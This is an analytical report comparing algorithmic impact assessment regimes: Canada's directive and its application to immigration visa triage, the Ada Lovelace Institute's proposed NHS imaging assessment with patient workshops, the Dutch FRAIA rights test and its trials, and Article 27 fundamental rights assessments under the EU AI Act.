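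Das and colleagues say the form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, and that only nine of the 65 ask for a longer written answer. Those totals are for the questionnaire released in June 2025. The portal record for the visa assessment dates from January 2022, and IRCC last modified it in January 2025, so the department must have filled in an earlier, shorter version. The mistake does not undermine the paper's complaint that yes-or-no answers reveal little about how a system works, but the complaint is about a form the government has since replaced with one that leaves more room for explanations.

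### A review older than the rules

Level II systems need an expert review. The visa system's review on the portal dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and the Government of Canada says in the portal record that the review does not cover everything the directive deals with.

The National Research Council's review of the modelling is fairly detailed. The reviewers examined how IRCC had trained and tested the decision trees. Refusals made up a small share of past cases, which makes it harder for a model to learn what distinguishes them, so IRCC had left out some of the approvals, and the reviewers examined this step too. They praised the approach as simple and clear, endorsed retraining the models every three months, and suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain. This is one of the few visible cases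 in which the need to explain decisions determined a design choice, though the directive was not the reason for it.

The reviewers paid much less attention to how officers decide cases. They also worked in the year of the Chinese pilot, long before the system handled applications from the rest of the world. If IRCC followed the three-month schedule, it had retrained the models about a dozen times by January 2022. An expert's approval of the method still has some value after that, but it cannot show how the current models treat applicants from Nigeria or India.

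### What applicants write on Reddit

To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues on 23 September 2025 downloaded 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts by similarity into 42 clusters, which two of the researchers then went through by hand. The researchers closely read the posts in the three clusters specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the collection, or roughly 160 posts.

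In one cluster, people whose applications had failed described their savings, jobs and family ties and asked strangers what was missing. The paper takes its title from a post about a man who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. People in another cluster compared the official processing times with their own. One had seen the estimate rise from around 210 days to more than 390, while another had received an answer after 270. The third cluster was about strategy, such as whether a US visa speeds up processing or whether a family should apply together.

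From the comparison, the paper derives three "asymmetries" between the official account and applicants' experience:

- **Epistemic:** experts and officials can follow the decision tree, but applicants never see the criteria and have to infer them from other people's cases. IRCC's assessment refers to bias testing by gender, while applicants mostly wonder about nationality and money.
- **Jurisdictional:** IRCC presents the rules as uniform, but applicants believe that their passport, travel history and place of application affect how long they wait and how closely officers look at them.
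- **Temporal-relational:** on the form, a refusal counts as moderate and reversible. For the applicant, months of waiting can use up a job offer or a wedding date. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, and officers had already refused them once.

The case for the epistemic asymmetry is the strongest because it rests on documents as well as posts. The published assessment does not explain what makes an application complex. IRCC's stated reason for not publishing the rules, given on the form for its work permit tool, is that doing so could help people get around them. Das and colleagues warn that applicants who have to rely on rumour may tailor or misrepresent their circumstances to fit it, which gives officers more to verify and delays everyone else. Neither the department nor the paper gives figures to show which effect is larger.

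The other two asymmetries depend mostly on what applicants believe, and their posts can't establish that the software refused or delayed anyone. Officers make every refusal, applicants don't know which tier their files were assigned to, and few of the posts mention algorithms. People who got their visas quickly have less reason to post, and the collection lacks posts that users or moderators had deleted. The researchers treat the posts as individual accounts, not as a sample of public opinion.

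They also argue that the system mainly helps people whose applications were already straightforward, while those with complicated cases go on waiting. That may be right, but officers who spend less time on routine files have more time for difficult ones, so the complicated cases might move faster too. The study did not have processing times for each tier before and after 2022, which would show whether they did, or a breakdown of those times by nationality, which would also test the jurisdictional claim.

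Some of the complaints may stem from a different tool, Chinook, which IRCC officers have used since 2018. It is based on Microsoft Excel and condenses an applicant's file into a short view. Immigration lawyers have linked it to refusals with generic reasons, while the department maintains that it isn't AI and makes no decisions. The seven assessments that IRCC listed in 2023 include one for software that can only approve applicants, but none for Chinook. The lack of AI would not exempt Chinook from the directive, but its age would, unless the department has significantly modified it since April 2020.

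### What the reviews of the directive changed

The Treasury Board must review the directive periodically, and its staff have been candid about the faults they found. Bitar and colleagues wrote their 2022 draft for consultation, and more than 30 stakeholder groups, including unions, universities and the Canadian Human Rights Commission, discussed the proposals. The April 2023 amendments included most of the recommendations. The table matches problems identified in the draft with the changes announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023).

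| Problem in the 2022 draft | Change in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Decisions about federal employees were out of scope, although software had already shortlisted candidates for executive posts | The directive covers internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening |
| Some departments published their assessments only after launch | Departments must publish before launch |
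| Departments could keep expert reviews to themselves, and no rule said when a review should happen | Departments must publish the review or a summary before launch |
| Clients had a right to a "meaningful explanation", which nobody had defined | Stronger rules on explanation |
| Departments did not have to justify automating a decision | New questions about the reasons for automation |
| Reviews fell due every six months, but the first set of amendments took over 18 months to finalise | Reviews every two years |

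The wider scope led to published assessments of tools for internal services such as staffing and pay, which the old text left out. In February 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) published an assessment of Knockri, a tool it planned to pilot in staffing. Two months later Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) published one for an AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases.

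Evidence that an assessment has made a system better is harder to find. Bitar and colleagues credit the directive with drawing attention to responsible AI, and say that many public bodies in Canada and abroad have used it as a model. But they give no example of a department that redesigned or abandoned a system because of what it learned from the questionnaire. Such cases may well exist, but if a team fixed a problem early, the published form would show only the corrected design.

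### Consequences for breaking the rules

As of the 2022 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had not disciplined anyone over the directive, although it had the means to do so. The government's general compliance framework starts with training and persuasion, and in severe cases allows financial penalties for officials and limits on a department's authority.

In its 2023 reply to parliament, IRCC reported that neither the department nor any employee had been found in breach. It also reported a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the latest Management Accountability Framework report, part of the government's own system for assessing how departments perform.

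The directive's loose rules make a clean compliance record less impressive. Departments that published their assessments late missed no deadline, because the directive did not set one until April 2023. IRCC's perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the visa system, whose published review was five years old by then and, according to the portal record, incomplete by the directive's standards.

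One goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify departmental compliance". The review proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for a system sign a report confirming that the department had followed the directive, and that the Secretariat publish a summary of these reports every year. The summary would matter more than the signed reports, which are still the departments' own accounts, because it would let outsiders see which departments had reported nothing.

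The review also proposed ruling out some uses altogether, which the questionnaire cannot do. Its examples included using software to infer people's emotions and judge their risk or abilities from them, and profiling individuals to predict crimes. The list would go into a separate directive on digital services.

The government's account of the June 2025 amendments mentions neither a yearly compliance summary nor any penalties.

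## The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for access to health data

Canadian departments assess their own systems and mostly approve them too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that Britain's Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, designed an AIA that leaves approval to a separate committee. Researchers and companies would have to complete the AIA before the committee, part of the English health service (NHS), decided whether to let them use NHS medical images.

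The images would come from the National Medical Imaging Platform, which the NHS AI Lab was planning at the time. The platform would hold chest X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from patients across the country. Developers need many such images to train a model. A model that looks for early lung cancer, for instance, learns from scans with and without suspicious growths. The Lab had built a smaller collection during the pandemic, the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database.

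### Why the images give the assessment force

Britain had no law requiring AIAs, so the institute needed another way to make developers take them seriously. *Algorithmic impact assessment* (Groves, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the committees that already decide who may use NHS patient data. Such a committee can require an AIA, question the team behind it, refuse access if the answers are poor, and withdraw access later. The committee is therefore an accountability forum that can impose a real sanction, a power Canada's peer reviewers lack.

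As Groves and colleagues acknowledge, the committee can only stop a project from going ahead with NHS data. A company could train its model on another country's scans and sell the product to English hospitals without doing the AIA. NHS England's *AI in imaging* describes a fund for speeding up the use of promising imaging tools, and the proposal would do nothing about tools that reached hospitals this way. Withdrawing access also matters less once a team has finished training its model.

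Other checks would still apply. The medicines regulator sorts medical software into risk classes, mainly by the danger to the individual patient. Research ethics committees look at how a team conducts its research, but not at the research's wider effects on society. Applicants would also submit a DPIA, which covers privacy. Groves and colleagues meant the AIA to cover what these checks miss, such as whether a product would work less well for some groups of patients, and to give patients a say.

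### How the institute developed it

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021) committed the institute to an independent study that would produce practical next steps for the platform. The Department of Health and Social Care funded the study with a £66,000 grant. The researchers reviewed the literature, studied the Lab's documents and held 20 interviews with Lab staff, clinicians, developers who might apply for the images, and others. They did not test the process on a real application.

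The interviews changed the design. In an earlier version, each applicant organised its own workshop with patients. Small companies and laboratories lacked the money and contacts to do this, and one interviewee wondered why patients would want to talk to a small company at all. Groves and colleagues also feared that applicants would play down patients' objections when they wrote up the discussion. They therefore made the NHS AI Lab responsible for organising the workshops.

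### From application to workshop

Suppose a start-up wants scans to train its lung cancer model. The first of the seven stages is what the institute calls a reflexive exercise, in which the team examines its own assumptions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a user guide for applicants, this takes three to five hours, including the writing up. The product is a completed template with four parts:

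- **The project:** what the system is for, what goes in and comes out, and who will use it or feel its effects.
- **Common ethical problems:** for example, whether it could widen health inequalities, increase surveillance or erode the skills of staff.
- **Scenarios:** the best case and the worst case, both when the system works as intended and when it fails, and what a hospital needs for the best case to happen.
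- **Harms:** who could suffer each one, how important and urgent it is, how hard it would be to detect and put right, and what the team plans to do about it.

The question about what a hospital needs has a practical basis in problems that a laboratory accuracy test would not reveal. Groves and colleagues describe a tool in Thailand that scanned retinas for diabetic eye disease. It caused delays where the internet connection or lighting was poor, and staff worked around the official procedure because patients struggled to reach the distant hospitals they were referred to.

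Unlike the Canadian form, the template produces no score. The institute left out risk levels because the medical device rules already have them and it wanted teams to consider a wider range of harms. Without a score, the start-up can't lower its obligations by collecting points, but the committee also has no simple way to compare applications.

The second stage is filtering. An administrator asks for missing information and declines applications with very large gaps. Committee members with no conflict of interest then review the project's scientific quality and the template. They can reject the template if the team has not finished it, has filled it with jargon or has identified an unacceptable impact that would put patients or clinicians at severe risk. A team rejected for a careless exercise can redo it.

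The last of those grounds could discourage applicants from being open about risks. At this stage the committee learns about a project's dangers mostly from the applicant, so a start-up that describes a disastrous worst case might never reach the workshop, while a vaguer competitor gets through. It would be safer to reject teams at this stage for failing to describe or plan for severe risks, and to judge the risks themselves only after patients have discussed them.

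### The patient workshop

The third stage of the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is a workshop, modelled on a citizens' jury, where developers meet the people affected. The institute planned it almost to the minute. AI Now's proposal called for public comment and Canada's questionnaire gives points for consultation, but neither prescribes such a meeting.

The Lab would recruit a panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public. The panel should vary in age, gender, region, ethnicity, income, health and access to care, but it does not have to be a statistical sample of the country. It should also include groups that usually have little say, if necessary through a representative, such as a worker from a migrant support organisation. The Lab could find panellists through a recruitment agency, at about £100 each, or through hospitals and community networks, which costs nothing extra but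 takes a lot of staff time. The Lab would pay panellists £20 to £30 an hour, including for reading and preparation.

After a two-hour introduction to AI and the platform, 8 to 12 of the panellists attend the three-hour workshop on the lung cancer model. The start-up explains its product in plain English for 20 minutes and takes questions for another 20. The panellists then spend 45 minutes to an hour discussing whom the product could help or harm, starting from the team's own scenarios. Meanwhile the developers watch, and speak only if the facilitator needs a fact from them. An expert on technology and society, ideally alongside a clinician, helps the panellists explore the issues.

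The panellists group the impacts they have found and vote on which matter most by placing dots beside them. The developers read the results during a break and return with questions. An NHS rapporteur writes an account of the meeting, which the panellists check before it goes to the committee.

Both the study and the user guide allow the facilitator to be a user researcher from the applicant's own organisation, provided that person stays impartial, which undermines the reason for moving the workshops to the Lab. Groves and colleagues also say they would prefer an organiser independent of both the applicants and the NHS, but they give the job to the Lab, which is part of the NHS. The rapporteur's account offers some protection, but it can only record objections that someone raised, and a facilitator has a lot of influence over which objections people raise.

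In the fourth stage, synthesis, the start-up revises its template to reflect the panellists' comments and adds plans for dealing with the harms they identified. The panellists have two to four weeks to comment on these plans by email. They can also tell the committee whether they think the project should be allowed, but they cannot stop the application. Groves and colleagues concede that the discussion may not change the product. They write that patients would ideally share in design decisions and meet again before the system is used.

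### The committee's decision and what follows

In the fifth stage, the committee compares the revised template with the rapporteur's account. If the start-up has left out an awkward objection, the committee can send the template back or refuse access. This comparison is probably the best safeguard in the design, because the applicant does not control all the evidence about itself.

The committee would have at least 11 members: an independent chair and deputy chair, two social scientists, one biomedical scientist, one computer scientist, one expert in law and data ethics, two patient representatives and two members of the NHS AI Lab. It would decide by majority vote after hearing from the project's lead researcher and a technical colleague.

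Some of the committee's questions are about procedure, such as whether the Lab recruited the panel properly and whether the team revised its answers afterwards. Others are about substance: whether the panel members agree with the scenarios, whether the project could affect some people more seriously than others, and whether a patient would find the plans for reducing harm reasonable. The committee can therefore refuse a project because of the harm it might do, which a court applying NEPA cannot. The institute does not set a limit on acceptable harm but expects one to emerge as decisions accumulate, so the first applicants would have little idea of the standard they had to meet.

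The chair refers a case to an appeals body if the committee cannot reach a majority, or if the project's leader has grave concerns that a decision puts the project at unreasonable risk. The draft rules do not give the patient panel the right to have a case referred.

Publication is the sixth stage. After the decision, the start-up has two weeks to add replies to the committee's concerns, and the Lab then puts the AIA on the platform's website with a named contact for questions. The institute's two documents differ on which AIAs must be published. In the study, the Lab publishes those that have been through both the reflexive exercise and the workshop, which would include projects the committee then turned down. The user guide requires only successful applicants to publish. This narrower rule spares rejected companies embarrassment and possible liability, but it hides the cases that would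 best show other developers and patients what the committee finds unacceptable. The committee may publish general observations about rejected applications, without names.

In the seventh stage, the start-up revises the AIA without a second workshop. It does this if the product, its purpose or its users change significantly, and in any case after two years. The committee can set an earlier date and make continued access depend on the revision.

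### Seven questions for other users of the method

Groves and colleagues do not think other organisations can copy the process as it stands, because few control something developers need as much as these images. Instead, they pose seven operational questions for anyone planning an AIA. The table shows the answers for the imaging design.

| Question | Answer for the imaging platform |
|---|---|
| How can an AIA work when there are few trained assessors or settled standards? | Use a data access committee, and tailor the questions to healthcare |
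| What has to happen first? | The Lab documents where the images come from, what patients consented to and which biases it has tested for |
| Who carries out the assessment? | The applicant starts, and the committee reviews the result |
| How can participation be meaningful? | Pay the panellists, and make developers answer them before the committee |
| What document comes out, and where does it go? | The completed template, on the platform's website |
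| Who decides whether the impacts are acceptable? | The committee, through its decision on access |
| Who will fund, evaluate and improve trials? | Largely open: the study lists the skills, money and measures a trial needs |

Groves and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether algorithmic impact assessments reduce harm. They wanted a trial to check whether developers consider more impacts than before, whether the people affected help to identify them, and whether the harms then become less common. Measuring the change in harms would take years, since a team may need a long time to turn a set of scans into a product that hospitals use.

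### Cost and patients' time

For a batch of five applications, the institute estimates £13,800 to £20,700 for panellists' pay, £3,000 for recruitment and £2,000 to £4,000 for administration. That is about £3,800 to £5,500 per application, before staff, venues and catering. But the pay estimate is based on all 30 panellists attending all five workshops, and the design requires only 8 to 12 at each. If 8 to 12 panellists attended each workshop and only they reviewed the resulting plans, pay would fall to about £4,600 to £9,400, and the cost per application to about £1,900 to £3,300.

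Either figure is small next to the cost of developing medical software. Groves and colleagues accept that the process would probably cost more than a DPIA, but argue that this is a necessary part of building AI for high-stakes care. The NHS would bear most of the cost, since the Lab would run the workshops. Applicants would spend about ten hours of a team's time, so a small laboratory could manage to apply.

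The demand on patients is harder to limit. Five workshops have 40 to 60 places, so each member of a panel of 30 attends one or two. With 20 applications, the panel would have to fill 160 to 240 places, or five to eight per member. The Lab's staff raised this problem and suggested sending only some projects to a workshop. The institute resisted, because someone would then have to guess which projects were risky before patients had discussed them, and would tend to pick the kinds of harm that regulators already know about. It proposed quarterly batches instead, and perhaps joint workshops for similar projects once the committee has more experience.

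Pay and batches make the work fairer, but they don't ensure that the panel includes people with relevant personal experience. A general panel of 30 might include nobody who has had lung cancer, and the same people would then discuss heart scans. The committee can help by inviting people with that experience to its own meetings, but these take place after the workshop.

### Assessing a product that does not exist yet

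Many applicants would come to the platform before they had built anything. This is the best time to change a design, but also when a team knows least about how the product will behave. The start-up can't yet say how often its model will miss a tumour, which hospitals will buy it or whether tired radiologists will trust it too much. A team that only wants to test a finished model can give much firmer answers.

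The institute relies on the later revisions to fill the gap. It leaves the monitoring of products in use to the medicines regulator, which already collects reports of incidents with medical devices, and admits that its AIA may identify harms without being able to remedy them. This division of labour is sensible for a device that injures a patient, but weaker for the slower, social harms that the AIA was supposed to bring into consideration, such as a gradual loss of trust among patients from one community, because those may never be reported as incidents.

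### Whether the committee is up to it

Committees of this kind mostly deal with privacy and the rights of the people whose data is used. Groves and colleagues doubt that the members would find it easy to judge effects on society as well. To help them, the proposal mixes disciplines on the committee, gives members a list of questions, lets them bring in outside experts with full voting rights, and relies on precedents building up. These remedies should work better over time than at the start, when the committee would have one computer scientist, a separate technical team for data security and no earlier cases.

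They also point out that two patient representatives among 11 members may have little influence, and suggest that one or two workshop panellists should ideally join the committee. They worry about the committee's independence as well, because it would sit inside the NHS, which wants AI to succeed, and might come under political pressure to approve a project. It would have no basis in law, so it could also lose its funding if NHS priorities changed.

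### What became of the platform and the trial

In February 2022, on the day the institute published its study, the British government announced a trial that would make the AIA part of the access process for both the Covid database and the proposed platform (*UK to pilot world-leading approach to improve ethical adoption of AI*). The government presented it as a way to "eradicate" bias in healthcare algorithms. The institute had promised far less for the process, which nobody had tested.

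The platform seems never to have opened. NHS England's *AI Imaging* describes plans to extend the Covid database into a wider collection, but NHS England does not appear to have announced a launch or a cancellation. Funding may have been a factor. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, a study for the Lab, advised it to use the Covid database to demonstrate the benefits and secure stable government funding. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reported in 2024 that the health department had instead cut the Lab's total budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million. The cut fits the institute's warning about funding, but that doesn't prove it ended the platform.

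It is also unclear what happened to the trial. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, carries a notice that the AI programme has been completed, but the text below it still says the AIA is "being trialled" with the Covid database. It gives no results or number of applicants. NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID)* summarises the access rules without mentioning the AIA. A Lab committee controls access, which is limited to Covid research and lasts a year. Under those rules, most teams would lose access to the images before the two-year revision was due.

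NHS England does not appear to have published an evaluation of the trial. It did commission an evaluation of the whole Lab, which the University of Edinburgh published in April 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). An evaluation of a programme that funded dozens of AI projects can't replace a test of the AIA. The institute's process is therefore still a detailed and well-reasoned plan, and there is no public evidence that a workshop has changed a product or that the committee has refused one.

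### Residents and workers

The patients in these workshops would be strangers brought together by the NHS. Two other non-profits have worked with people who already have something in common. Data & Society has worked with residents of San José, California. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, has designed a workplace AIA in which employees take part. Groves and colleagues cite that organisation's 2021 work on AI in hiring among the studies that call for wider participation.

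Residents who dislike what they learn about a city's software can go to council meetings and vote against the officials who bought it. Patients have no comparable power over a start-up, so the imaging design needs a committee to act for them. Employees see every day what a scheduling or monitoring system does, so they can report problems long after a one-off panel has ended. But they also depend on the organisation they are assessing. A warehouse worker may need a union or a promise of anonymity before calling the employer's software dangerous, whereas a patient can say the same of the lung cancer model without risk.

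## Fundamental rights assessments in the Netherlands and EU law

In the Netherlands, officials who want to use an algorithm assess it themselves, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted patients and a committee to question the people behind a system. Utrecht University wrote the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the interior ministry in 2021. Staff from different parts of a public body work through its long list of questions together, then decide whether the algorithm's benefits justify its effects on people's rights. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many public bodies and some companies to carry out a shorter assessment.

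The FRAIA appeared in the year the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. It chose whom to check partly with a risk model that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The repayment rules added to the harm, since a small mistake on a form could cost a family its benefit for the whole year. *FRAIA* (Muis, 2024), a presentation by one of the tool's four authors, gives the scandal as background. The tax authority was also one of four public bodies that tried out the tool in early 2021.

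An accuracy test of the risk model would not have revealed the repayment rule. The FRAIA therefore covers the decisions around an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.

### Why, what and how

The English edition, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), is 99 pages long and lists 16 roles that could take part, from data scientist to communications specialist. The group writes down its answers and reasons but, unlike Canadian departments, does not add up points.

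Part 1 is about why the organisation wants an algorithm. The welfare office would describe the problem, explain why software would solve it better than a non-digital method, and set objectives specific enough to measure later. It would also name the public values the software serves and those it could damage. The algorithm is ruled out at this stage if it affects people's rights without a clear legal basis, or if the organisation cannot say who is responsible for what. The group also sketches an exit strategy, because an organisation that has spent a lot on a project may feel that it can't abandon it.

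In Part 2, the group examines the data's sources, quality, biases and security, then the algorithm's accuracy and whether staff can explain it. The guide warns that a model can still learn the wrong thing from good data. Developers once trained a model to tell huskies from wolves, using equal numbers of pictures of each. The wolves mostly stood in snow and the dogs on grass, so the model learned to recognise the background. A group that has no idea yet what type of algorithm it will use can stop at this point and come back later.

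In Part 3, the group discusses how the system will be used: which decisions depend on the output, whether staff have the skill and authority to depart from it, what happens to citizens, and how the organisation will explain and check the system. In answering one question, about what consequences auditors and regulators can impose, the group has to think about an accountability forum, but the assessment doesn't create one.

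A citizen panel or an interest group may join the discussion of some questions in Parts 1 and 3. For Part 4, on fundamental rights, the guide requires only the project leader, an expert in the policy area and a legal adviser. It calls citizens' involvement in this part "desirable" but doesn't require it, so a welfare office could judge how badly its software treats claimants without consulting any of them.

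### How the rights test works

Governments may restrict most fundamental rights if they have a good enough reason. Part 4 has seven steps for deciding whether they do, and the group repeats them for each right that the algorithm affects:

1. **Right:** identify the right. The group always checks equal treatment, data protection and procedural rights, such as the right to challenge a decision, and then goes through a longer list.
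2. **Specific law:** find out whether a law already regulates the matter. If the law covers it fully, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for personal data, the group applies that law and skips the remaining steps.
3. **Seriousness:** give the interference a colour. Red means that it comes close to the core of the right, yellow is in between and green is minor. For freedom of movement, a full lockdown enforced with fines would be red, and a duty to give notice of an event would be green.
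4. **Objectives:** restate what the algorithm is for.
5. **Effectiveness:** judge whether the algorithm will achieve those objectives.
6. **Necessity:** look for another method, or an added safeguard, that would achieve them with less harm to the right.
7. **Proportionality:** decide whether the objectives are important enough to justify the harm that remains.

The colour determines how much evidence the group needs in the later steps. If the code is red, for instance, many false alarms may be reason enough to drop the algorithm.

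The guide includes a fictitious example, an algorithm that predicts social security fraud, which closely resembles the welfare office case. The algorithm affects, among other rights, the ban on indirect discrimination by national origin. Indirect discrimination means using a criterion that looks neutral, such as language, but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Dutch equal treatment law applies but allows indirect discrimination to be justified, so the group continues the assessment. It chooses red because investigators would check some groups sooner than others, which can stigmatise those groups. The objectives are to fight fraud, spend public money well and work efficiently.

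The guide leaves most of its reasoning on effectiveness and necessity blank, so invented numbers may help. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and can investigate 500. Immigrants make up a fifth of the 9,800 honest claimants. The office compares three ways of choosing which 500 claims to investigate.

| Method | Frauds found | Honest immigrants investigated | Other honest claimants investigated |
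|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 98 | 392 |
| Full model | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Model without language data | 90 | 120 | 290 |

The full model is clearly effective, as it finds ten times as many frauds as random selection. But it selects about 10 per cent of honest immigrants for investigation, compared with under 3 per cent of other honest claimants. It probably fails on necessity, because the model without language data finds almost as many frauds and selects 80 fewer honest immigrants. The guide has no fixed rule for an alternative that works slightly less well, but it treats unresolved doubts about necessity as a very good reason to reject an algorithm with a red or yellow code.

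The group then repeats the steps for the second model. Compared with random choice, this model finds 80 more frauds and investigates 80 fewer honest people overall, but it investigates 22 more honest immigrants. Calculation cannot settle whether that is proportionate, because the answer depends on how much weight the group gives to unequal suspicion. In the guide's own example, the group accepts that the algorithm is effective and, with safeguards, necessary, but answers "no" at the last step because a protected group could still suffer heavily and be stigmatised, and the benefits do not outweigh that.

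The fictitious algorithm gets a passing green code for another right, the right to an effective remedy. This does not offset the discrimination, though it could under Canada's points system.

The weak point is the choice of colour, because the people who choose are the ones who want the algorithm and, according to the guide itself, there is no objectively right answer. If they choose yellow, every later step becomes easier to pass. Outsiders could use the written reasons to challenge the choice, but only if they get to read them. A "no" isn't binding either, since the group then goes back to look for safeguards or alternatives.

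### Fifteen trials

The interior ministry paid for trials of the FRAIA in 2023 and 2024. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 of them, one still unfinished at the time. Eight took place in municipalities and two in provinces, and the others were at bodies including the tax authority, the education inspectorate and the military police. The algorithms ranged from simple business rules to machine learning.

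The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. Groups had 3 to 20 members. Moderators from Utrecht University or the government's IT guild kept the discussion moving while someone typed the answers on a shared screen.

The standard timetable set aside only one of the five hours for Part 4, which participants often found complicated. An hour is short for working through seven steps for several rights, even though moderators sometimes prepared in advance. Some groups finished early, but several others couldn't complete the FRAIA in the time allotted. The IT guild's moderators often wanted to examine issues such as data quality in more depth, while Utrecht's moderators thought the organisation should do this afterwards.

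Participants liked the discussions, and some who had been sceptical at first said they valued hearing how colleagues in other roles saw the algorithm. One organisation said the process had revealed problems it needed to act on, even outside the project. Some groups found serious ethical problems even though the algorithm affected no fundamental right, and reported these problems to the people responsible.

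They also had several complaints:

- **Choosing a case:** some organisations couldn't tell whether their software counted as an algorithm or affected a fundamental right.
- **Answering:** the guide does not say when an answer is good enough.
- **Duplication:** the vast majority said that the FRAIA repeated questions from their DPIA.
- **Outside developers:** several found the sessions very time-consuming and said they would have to charge clients for the time.

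Straatman and colleagues recommend a short preliminary scan, so that organisations reserve the full process for high-risk algorithms. They also recommend groups of four to eight people meeting in person, an independent moderator, a shared pool of moderators for small municipalities, and a version of the FRAIA that incorporates the DPIA. They warn that organisations could treat the FRAIA as a checkbox exercise, in which staff write whatever gets the project approved.

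The praise should be read with some caution, as Straatman and colleagues partly acknowledge. The organisations volunteered and chose their own cases, so the most controversial algorithms were less likely to appear, and the organisers still struggled to find enough participants. Utrecht University also wrote the FRAIA and, according to its Centre for Digital Humanities, sells courses on it, so it was partly evaluating its own product. Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, draw on the same fifteen trials, so their article is not independent confirmation.

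The trials also provide little evidence about results. Almost all the algorithms were already built or in use, and algorithms are harder to reject at that stage. Utrecht's researchers normally did not see the completed documents, and the report gives no example of an organisation that dropped an algorithm because of the FRAIA. The report is good evidence that officials find the conversation worthwhile, but not that citizens are better off because of the assessments.

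The Dutch cabinet has said that new high-risk government algorithms must undergo a human rights assessment, but it has not made the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) itself compulsory. Citizens cannot easily check whether an assessment was done. Organisations can publish the result in the national Algorithm Register. According to ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil society law, registration is still voluntary, though the government intends to make it compulsory for algorithms with a large impact.

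### Who must carry out an assessment under Article 27

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, not on the developer that built it. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended article, which covers two groups.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The remaining uses cover biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

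The other group consists of all organisations, public or private, that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

A public university that ranks applicants with AI therefore needs a FRIA, as does a bank that uses AI to score borrowers. A private manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI does not, although the Act also treats that use as high-risk. The welfare office's fraud scores probably fall under the article, because the office is a public body, the scores lead staff to withhold payments, and Annex III includes AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

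The Act covers only AI, so a welfare office that ranked claims with rules written entirely by its own staff would not need a FRIA. The FRAIA and Canada's directive both cover such rules. A deployer also doesn't need a FRIA if the developer concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though it appears in Annex III. The developer must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, as the fraud scores do.

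### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 of the EU AI Act lists six items that a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. Most have a counterpart in Part 3 of the FRAIA, so a Dutch office that has completed a FRAIA already has much of the material.

| Required content | What the welfare office might write | Related FRAIA topic |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Staff investigate the claims with the highest scores and withhold payment meanwhile | Decisions based on the output |
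| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | For every new claim during a three-year contract | Period of use |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants and their children, including immigrant families | Groups the algorithm concerns |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the developer's information | Honest families miss their rent, immigrants more often than others | Discrimination, stigma and other adverse effects |
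| (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | An investigator reads the file before stopping a payment | The role of humans |
| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager restores the payment within three days | Procedures and legal protection |

Items (d) and (e) rely on the developer's instructions, which may describe the software well but contain little information about the claimants in a particular city. Item (f) concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. Repaying a family quickly helps them, but preventing the error is still necessary.

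The bigger omission is the second half of the Dutch rights test. Article 27 does not require deployers to show that a system is effective, look for a less harmful alternative or weigh the benefits against the harm. The office could file a complete FRIA stating that its software wrongly flags immigrants four times as often as others and describing its complaints desk. This would satisfy Article 27, though equality law might still forbid the software.

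The article does not require consultation either, though the Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

### Filing, updating and reuse

The deployer must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, of the results by submitting a completed questionnaire. The deployer may be exempt from notifying the authority if the authority has allowed early use of the system for an exceptional reason, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the authority to reply, and the deployer does not have to wait for approval.

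The deployer must update the information when it considers that any of the six items has changed. There is no fixed schedule, so an office that doesn't monitor its error rates may never notice that an update is due.

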